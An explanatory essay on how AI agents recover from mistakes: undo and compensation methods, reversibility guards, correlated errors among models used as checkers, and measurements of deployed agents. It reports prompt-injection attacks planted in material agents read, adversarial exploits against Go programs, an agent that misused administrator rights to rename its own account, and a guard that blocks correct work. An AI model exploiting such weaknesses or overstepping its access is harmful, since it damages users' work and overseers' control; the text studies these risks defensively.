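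OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April, partly to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, usually because they were losing. Without these, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

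One team won ten of the 42 games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at most four of them won more than once. ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak based on one strategy. The players avoided group fights, where the program excelled, and attacked along separate paths. They stopped the program's computer-controlled soldiers from reaching their base, which made their buildings much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which the program hadn't learned to handle well, to attack its buildings and escape.

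These wins can't have been luck. A team with a 1% chance of winning, the average for completed games, would have had a one in 10²⁰ chance of winning ten in a row. The players had found a strategy that worked repeatedly, but they may also have been unusually good, so it might not have worked for everyone.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses together but that none had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" typical of hand-programmed opponents, as quoted in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Only 115 people were on winning teams, and most of them held the game's highest rank, which supports his claim that the program was not easy to exploit. But exploits that take skill also count, and the public had only four days to look for them.

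A later experiment shows that OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is a poor guide to its worst-case performance. OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, with about a fifth of the computing power, to check whether training from scratch would work as well as its method of continuous training. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If the game gives both sides equal chances overall, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50, about the same as KataGo's. But Rerun was a stronger player in general, unlike KataGo's attacker, and the exploitability score doesn't distinguish between having a strange blind spot and losing to a better player.

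### When opponents start to search

A crowd can find a weakness that almost none of its members would find alone. If each team had a 1 in 3,000 chance of discovering a winning strategy during the event, the chance that at least one of 3,193 teams would do so is about two in three. The program's total losses then depend on how quickly other teams copy the strategy. Players exchanged ideas about beating OpenAI Five on Reddit and Discord, but the team with ten wins was still an exception when the event ended.

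OpenAI Five didn't learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. nadipity, one of the program's developers, said that one advantage people had over it was that they could learn from one game to the next.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learns to profit from flawed opponents, including some that it never faced in training. The paper also calculates the most that a perfect adversary could win from each opponent in Leduc poker, a tiny version of the game. A fixed habit can be easier to exploit than random play, since the adversary could win about a third more from one simple bluffing program than from a program that played at random.

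Whether to tolerate a weakness depends on how likely the opponent is to find it. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) imagines a chess player choosing between a safe move that is certain to win a pawn and a risky one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to a single one. If a pawn is worth 1 point, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the opponent finds that reply with probability *p*, the risky move gains 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p* points on average. This is better than the safe move's 1 point if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

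Against a beginner, the risky move may well be better. But if the same opponent can replay the position many times, or study it with a computer, *p* will rise towards 1, and the player should switch to the safe move before *p* passes 29%. A program with a fixed strategy can't switch, however good its results have been so far.

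## Experiments on agents that can undo, repair or ask

A poker player can't take back a bet. Agents outside games can often undo an action, such as by restoring a file or cancelling a booking, or ask somebody for help before they continue. Researchers have tested how much these options help, first with simulated robots and more recently with agents built on language models.

### Robots that learn to go back

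A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to set up the task again after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Each robot learned one strategy for the task and another for getting back to the starting position. It also learned to estimate how well it could get back after a move. If the estimate was too low, the robot cancelled the move and returned to the start. It needed a person only if its attempts to return had failed.

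In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck towards a target and could knock it out of reach. The arm eventually did as well as one trained the usual way, with half as many manual resets. In another, a running robot could fall off a cliff. It needed about a tenth as many resets as usual and ended up running better, probably because it spent less of its practice time stuck.

Because a robot's estimate may be wrong in situations it has never seen, the researchers gave each robot 20 separate estimates and made it turn back if any was too low. With a single estimate, the robot with the puck failed to learn its task and still needed many resets.

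The method can't solve Heaven or Hell, though, because a robot learns to avoid a cliff only after falling off that cliff or a similar one. Such falls are harmless in a simulation. The method also treats all resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a puck that has rolled away.

### Robots that call for help

A robot that has dropped a peg off the table may keep practising uselessly until somebody notices. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a simulated robot could still recover. When the estimate fell below 50%, the robot asked for a reset.

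The classifier learns from examples that a person has labelled. The researchers kept the labelling short by using the fact that once a robot can't recover, it stays that way for the rest of the attempt. The person first looks at the middle of the recording. If the robot could still recover at that point, the accident came later, and otherwise it had already happened. By repeatedly halving the recording, the person can find the accident among 100,000 steps with about 17 judgements.

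In two tasks where objects could fall out of reach, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets during training, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. Their requests also became rarer as they learned. A low number of requests doesn't by itself show that a robot asks well, because an earlier method with no rule for asking used only ten resets and its robot made no meaningful progress.

These robots called for help after they got stuck, whereas the agents in the mentor theorems ask before they act. Calling for help afterwards works if a peg has fallen on the floor, but not if it has broken.

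### Restoring, compensating and asking first

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of state that a language-model agent has to restore, its working record and the changes it has made in the world. Software can always cut the record back to an earlier point, but deleting a flight booking from the record, for example, doesn't cancel the booking.

Software can save a copy of either kind of state (a checkpoint) and return to it later. When the exact state can't be restored, the agent may be able to take a compensating action, such as cancelling the flight for a fee. For actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for, the main protection is to get approval first.

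Going back further than necessary wastes good work. Zhai and colleagues studied agents whose users changed their instructions halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, and returns to the step before it. In tests with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting again but discarded only about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

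Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use an idea from databases called a saga, which pairs every action with a compensating one. Suppose an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne, in that order. If the last booking fails, the agent cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel and then the flight, and makes a new plan. In general, if action *j* fails, the agent carries out

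*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁,

where *C*ᵢ compensates for action *i*. The traveller may still lose the cancellation fees.

To do this, the agent needs a reliable record of what it has already done. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, the language model DeepSeek R1 had to revise the travel plans for a wedding after a 1 p.m. traffic alert. It sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although the driver had arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM stores completed actions outside the model so that a new plan can't rewrite them. Chang and Geng examined four planning problems case by case, so their tests illustrate this kind of error but don't measure how often SagaLLM prevents it.

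### Undoing repairs that make things worse

STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services, has a precise rule for when to undo. As Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe it, the system scores how bad a fault is:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights are positive numbers. STRATUS records the state of the service, runs up to 20 commands and calculates the severity again. If the severity has risen or the service has crashed, it reverses the commands, starting with the last. Otherwise it keeps the changes.

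In one of the paper's examples, STRATUS installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and severity returns to 15. In another, moving work off a machine temporarily raises severity from 12 to 18 but then lowers it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. Every attempt ends at or below its starting severity, so a series of attempts can't leave the service worse than it began.

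On two sets of test problems, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to undo, which lets an agent reverse a bad repair and safely try another.

The guarantee assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS therefore refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with milder ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. The guarantee also covers only the state after each attempt. Undoing the installation of the faulty program doesn't make up for any outage that customers suffered while it was running.

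### Refusing actions that have no way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool can reverse its effects and how completely. POLAR uses this list to score each proposed action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). An action that can only be compensated for loses points for whatever the compensation fails to recover. A series of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and POLAR refuses anything below 0.80.

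Suppose the person is certain that a cancellation is possible. If cancelling loses 10% of the booking's value, the booking scores 0.9 and goes ahead. If cancelling loses 30%, the booking scores 0.7 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The guard improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Some of the largest changes in each direction were:

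| Model | Company | Score without guard | Score with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | Airline | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Airline | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Shop | 0.46 | 0.21 |

At the airline, the guard raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered those of the two strongest, probably because it blocks correct irreversible actions as well as mistaken ones. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so more of the actions it blocks for them are correct.

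These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. Even if Qwen3.5's lower score means 12 fewer completed tasks in every 100, the guard could be worthwhile if it prevented one mistake more harmful than leaving those 12 tasks undone.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi, who set the three requirements for exact restoration, also sort actions into five classes and apply them to 536 tools that agents can use:

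| Class | What the agent can recover | Suggested rule | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable state, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
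| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would make up for the action | Never act alone | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. These are shares of the available tools, so they don't show how often agents use each one.

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of AI suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the drafts, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. The drafts may therefore overstate how reversible the tools are, but Sufi's ratings aren't an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and had seen an AI's suggestions.

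Waghmare and Sufi also tested a guard based on the classes, using 2,158 recorded runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The researchers could link 29 of 47 successful attacks to a particular action.

A simpler rule, which asks for approval before the agent changes anything, would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. The guard would have paused all 29, because once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. It catches the other 11 only because it counts web visits as a way to send data out. A request to open a web page can carry private information to whoever runs the site, even though it looks like reading.

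The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, only nine more times than the simpler rule. But that is still about 1.6 requests per run, and it would have interrupted 85% of the ordinary runs that had originally succeeded. The test only replayed recorded runs, so it can't show whether users would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit.

### Undoing somebody else's work

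Restoring a saved copy of a file erases any work that a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi compared this with two safer ways of reversing an agent's edit:

- A cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had touched the file since, so it left both edits in place.
- A merge compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, provided that the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file alone.

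The same problem arose in Git and in a database. In Git, a command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In the database, an agent had created a table and a colleague had added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent started, but it also erased the colleague's row.

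*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes undo across several systems as an open problem, because one task may change files, a database and a web service, which each keep old versions differently or not at all. The paper proposes attaching the same identifier to every change a task makes. Software could then reverse one agent's changes without affecting another's.

### When the agent can't tell what happened

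Repair is harder when an agent doesn't know whether its last action worked. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) created faults like this in simulated business tasks. They ran every task with and without the fault, and counted recoveries only on tasks the agent could complete without it. Two small open-weight models completed 84% of tasks without a fault. When the confirmation got lost, they recovered in 47% of cases, averaged over three recovery methods. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of tasks without a fault. With the simplest recovery method, which sends the request again, they recovered in 21% of cases, compared with 43% for the small models.

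On four of the tasks, the researchers varied the moment of the fault and also tried a method that checks whether the action went through before repeating it. The commercial models recovered at these rates:

| When the fault occurred | Send again | Check, then send again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

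Checking helps only if the agent can see the current state and repair it. In three of the four tasks, the agent never recovered from an interruption.

The largest improvement came from changing the services rather than the agents. The researchers labelled every request and made the services ignore any request whose label they had already handled. The commercial models then recovered in 97% of cases across all 12 tasks, with no duplicate actions. Software imposed the retry methods, so the low recovery rates without this change reflect those methods as well as the models' judgement. None of the four models is among the strongest of 2026.

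Duplicates can also go unnoticed when a task appears to have succeeded. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents were already good at recording invoices, but checking before each retry still reduced duplicate records.

### Small errors over long tasks

Even rare errors can ruin a long task if nobody repairs them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that would spoil the whole task. It gets through 100 steps without one 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its success rate rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In general,

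chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ,

where *e* is the chance of an error per step, *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, and *n* is the number of steps. Repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

To repair an error, the agent has to notice it and be able to reverse it. If it notices half its errors and can reverse nine in ten of those, it succeeds in 58% of 100-step tasks. A perfect undo function would raise this only to 61%, whereas noticing nine errors in ten would raise it to 83%. The formula holds only if errors are independent and repairs use no time or resources, so real agents may do worse.

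Vending-Bench tests agents on a very long task, running a simulated vending business. According to the summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), every model had some runs that went off course because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The individual decisions are simple, and no adversary caused these mistakes. But a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so even a rare mistake has many chances to occur.

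Those results date from early 2025, and models have improved quickly since. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold between early 2025 and the end of 2026, so newer models should go off course less often when running a business for the same length of time.

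Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents to find out where the errors began. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

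Undo alone would not have rescued most of these 95 runs. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in 35. In another 56, the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

The study's main limits are that a language model did the annotation and that all the runs were failures. Because there were no successful runs, the figures can't show how often agents repair their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful coding runs, which suggests that they often do. In the failed runs, though, agents seem to have had more trouble noticing errors than reversing them.

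An agent can't repair some ordinary mistakes even if it notices them at once. In an example from *FIRE* (2026), an agent had to recover data from a damaged database. It opened the only copy before copying the log of recent changes, and opening it altered the data it was supposed to recover. Making a copy first would have prevented the damage.

### Knowing when to ask

Asking for help works only if the request reaches somebody who can answer it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name, an error that restoring the agent's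 memory would not have fixed.

An agent that asks only when it recognises a problem will also miss many chances to ask. KataGo would not have asked about its rings, and neither would the agents that overlooked the evidence in most of the failed runs.

A guard that asks about certain types of action doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in this way, but it interrupts a lot of harmless work. Xie and colleagues' robots asked much more selectively, but they needed about 1,000 to 9,000 labels per task showing which states were beyond recovery. Each task also had only one main kind of accident, whereas an agent with hundreds of tools can cause many more kinds.

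*FIRE* points out that an agent may repair its work whenever an interruption makes it look again, whatever the message says. An experiment that compares a guarded agent with an unguarded one can't separate this effect from the effect of the rule that triggers the interruption.

Whether an agent should ask for approval depends on how much loss a mistake would cause, allowing for any repair. Suppose approval takes one minute of a person's time, and 1% of the agent's actions are mistakes that would each destroy eight hours of work. If the person catches every mistake, each request saves an average of 4.8 minutes. If version control can restore the work in five minutes, the saving falls to three seconds, and the agent should act without asking. Even without version control, asking isn't worthwhile if the person has grown so used to approving requests that they catch only one mistake in ten, because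 each request then saves less than half a minute on average.

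## Experiments on redundancy: whether backups fail together

Adding reviewers helps catch more of an agent's mistakes only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses are errors that the other two also miss, all three miss 2.5% of errors, or one in 40. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring this figure below 2.5%.

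This is an example of correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail on the same input because they share a flaw. It is less of a problem for machine parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that these parts tend to fail independently, so spares can greatly improve reliability. Software doesn't wear out, but if a program has a design fault, a second copy has the same fault and gives the same wrong answer.

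### Programs written separately

One possible solution is to run several versions of the program, each written separately by a different person, and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

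This produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

If failures are independent and version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chances that no version fails on an input and that exactly one does are

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇) and *P*₁ = *P*₀ Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ).

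The probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ is the probability that none fail and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

The versions were good programs individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But about half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so students having the same teachers can't be the only cause.

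The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They considered the programming casual, the 200 tests inadequate and the program too small to allow much diversity. They also said they had found few identical faults in their own experiments.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The students had also tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and a later study found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused shared failures. The critics' own specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity among the programs.

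Knight and Leveson's most important reply was that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can have different faults and still fail on the same difficult input. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested independence on 20 other programs and also rejected it. The critics may still have been right that better development methods would make programs fail together less often, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment.

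Voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, about one-seventeenth as many as a single version did. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

That difference matters most where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent when failure rates must be that low. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a single machine would have to be tested for more than 100,000 years, on average, before it failed.

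### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of students. It combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs in a million. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

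Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the remaining third failed about 416 times each on average, so they were no more reliable than a typical single program. A group's protection depended almost entirely on whether two of its members shared a serious fault, which a developer may not know in advance.

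### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

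Some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would produce. But agreement was also higher between models that came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. Even after allowing for these similarities, it was higher between more accurate models, so replacing weak checkers with stronger ones may make the remaining errors more alike.

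Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. The formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If it is 1, any number of judges is worth one vote.

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

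The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The human annotators weren't fully independent either, but they had more effective votes, at 5.8.

Choosing judges from different families helps only moderately. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product descriptions, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent advantage from mixing families, and its ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

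The studies also differ on whether a panel does better than its best judge. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by a negligible 0.2 percentage points in one test and did worse in two others. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, although its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel with equal votes can do worse than its best judge when that judge is much better than the rest. In one of Kohli's tests, the best judge scored 84% and the panel 78%. But a developer may not know beforehand which judge is best.

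### When a model checks its own family

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An agent may look more reliable than it is when a closely related model checks it.

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can still improve its own work by checking it. The checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can focus on one claim, look up a source not opened during the first attempt, or repeat a calculation. It can also follow a checklist written by people, which may include a requirement that every attempt missed.

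These methods work well against carelessness, because a second look may catch what the first one missed. They work less well when the model has the same mistaken belief every time. If an agent wrongly thinks that a command only previews a deletion, a second copy reading the same plan will probably approve it. But a copy that runs the command on a disposable folder will see the files disappear.

### One attack, several Go programs

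Wang and colleagues tested whether different Go programs share a weakness. They took an attacker that had trained only against KataGo, whose rings of stones it captures, and played it without retraining against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

This is weaker evidence for diversity than the same attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo makes it seem. When the attacker searched ahead, it still used KataGo's network to predict its new opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

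Even these few wins point to a serious flaw. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that winning 3.5% of games against the world's best human would put a player in roughly the top 250, yet this attacker loses to weak amateurs. The attacker won by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo.

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, could adapt the idea to each opponent as he played. He beat Leela Zero at a setting that even top professionals normally can't beat. Other players repeated the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wu, KataGo's creator, set up ring positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misevaluated them too.

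Adapting the attack made it much more effective against the program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different type of network. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against this program, but a retrained one won 78%, even though the program searched far more before each move in the second test.

The win rate of an unadapted attack is therefore a poor measure of whether two programs share a flaw, because it also depends on how closely the attack fits the first program's habits. Even an older version of KataGo offered some protection against an unadapted attack. The earlier attacker, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon, won over 99% of games against the latest version playing without search, but its win rate against an older version fell to about 22% as the attacker trained further.

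If a developer let KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo vote on every move, the unadapted attacker would probably lose most of its games, because two of the three programs usually resist it. But all three misjudge rings, so an attacker trained against the whole panel could probably get a majority to vote for a losing move. In an indifferent environment, such a panel might be worth having simply because the programs have different habits.

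### Safeguards that don't share the agent's judgement

So far the redundancy has been in agents, meaning several programs or models that judge the same question. Redundancy of means gives an agent other ways to survive a wrong judgement, such as backups, spare resources or human review. A flaw that the models share affects these safeguards differently:

| Safeguard | Effect of a flaw that the models share |
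|---|---|
| A second copy of the same model | Usually defeats it, unless the copy has new evidence |
| A different model | Often defeats it |
| A human reviewer | Usually leaves it working, if the person examines the work directly |
| A backup that the agent can't change | Leaves it working, but somebody has to notice the damage |
| Spare money or time | Leaves it working, unless the same flaw can use that up too |

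A backup works because it stores the old file without judging whether the new one is better. Human review relies on judgement, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with students shows that people share blind spots too. But people's blind spots may differ from a model's. For example, an amateur Go player can easily defend the ring that the model fails to defend. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary loses much of this advantage, because the summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

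Some safety systems combine the two kinds. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps. If their results differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. In both cases, the second program only has to reveal a fault, and a separate safeguard then keeps people safe. But a shared flaw can make both programs give the same wrong answer, in which case nothing triggers the safeguard.

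### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model share all of its flaws, but they may not fail at the same time. If a thousand people play KataGo, dangerous rings will turn up by accident in different games on different days. The copies fail together only if something triggers the same flaw in all of them at once, such as an attacker, a software update or a news story they all read.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of failing each day, and its staff can repair 20 a day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day and the staff nearly always keep up. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 fail together on one day in every hundred. The average is still ten failures a day, but the last copy waits 50 days for repair. In the formula *pfU*, *p* and *f* are the same as before, but *U* is larger because repairs take longer. The company also can't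 move work to healthy copies, because every copy has failed.

Customers can lose their alternatives too. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If every firm uses the same model, the same 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere, however many firms there are. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom a shared model misjudges can't get an interview by applying to another firm that uses it.

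Copies can also distort a vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that a large family of nearly identical models casts many votes but provides about one independent vote. Five copies of one model can therefore outvote two better-informed models. The paper's remedy is to give each family a single vote.

Running many copies also makes a weakness more attractive to attack. If finding a flaw costs £100,000 and exploiting it earns £200 per copy, an attacker would lose money attacking one copy but make a £100,000 profit attacking 1,000.

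Once developers find a repair, they can apply it to every copy of a program, whereas a mixture of different programs may need several repairs. But a faulty update can break every copy at once. Developers can reduce this risk by updating a few copies first, so that the others keep working if the update fails.

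## Records of deployed agents: how often mistakes can be repaired, and what happens when they cannot

Researchers choose the tasks in an experiment, so experiments can't show how often agents in ordinary use do things that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to an answer. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, with these results:

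- 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The 0.8% is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible. An agent may have a tool for closing accounts and use it once a year, while it reads files hundreds of times a day.

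### What the count covers

The figures for safeguards and human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels were nearly always right when they indicated that nobody was involved, but they sometimes indicated a person where there was none. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades agents ordered took place.

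Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. If only 0.2% of actions in software were irreversible, the rate elsewhere would need to be about 1.4% to match the overall rate. The sample also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic expected riskier uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries.

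The three percentages can't be combined to find how many irreversible actions the agents took with nobody involved. If people were equally likely to be involved in every kind of action, the sample would contain about 2,200 such actions. But people might have been involved in all 8,000 or so irreversible actions, or in none. They seemed to be involved less often when the work was harder. Claude found that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

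### From one action to a whole run

A rate per action can make a long run look safer than it is. If each action has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a run of *n* actions contains at least one is 1 − 0.992ⁿ:

| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

Real actions are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that tidies code may send none. Suppose all the irreversible actions occur in a tenth of the runs, where they make up 8% of the actions. The overall rate is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of 100-action runs contain an irreversible action. Anthropic's data can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it has no reliable way to link separate calls from its customers' agents into runs.

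Most irreversible actions are also not mistakes. A correct email sent to the right customer does no harm by being permanent. If 1% of irreversible actions were mistakes, a 100-action run would have about a 0.8% chance of containing an irreversible mistake, again assuming independence.

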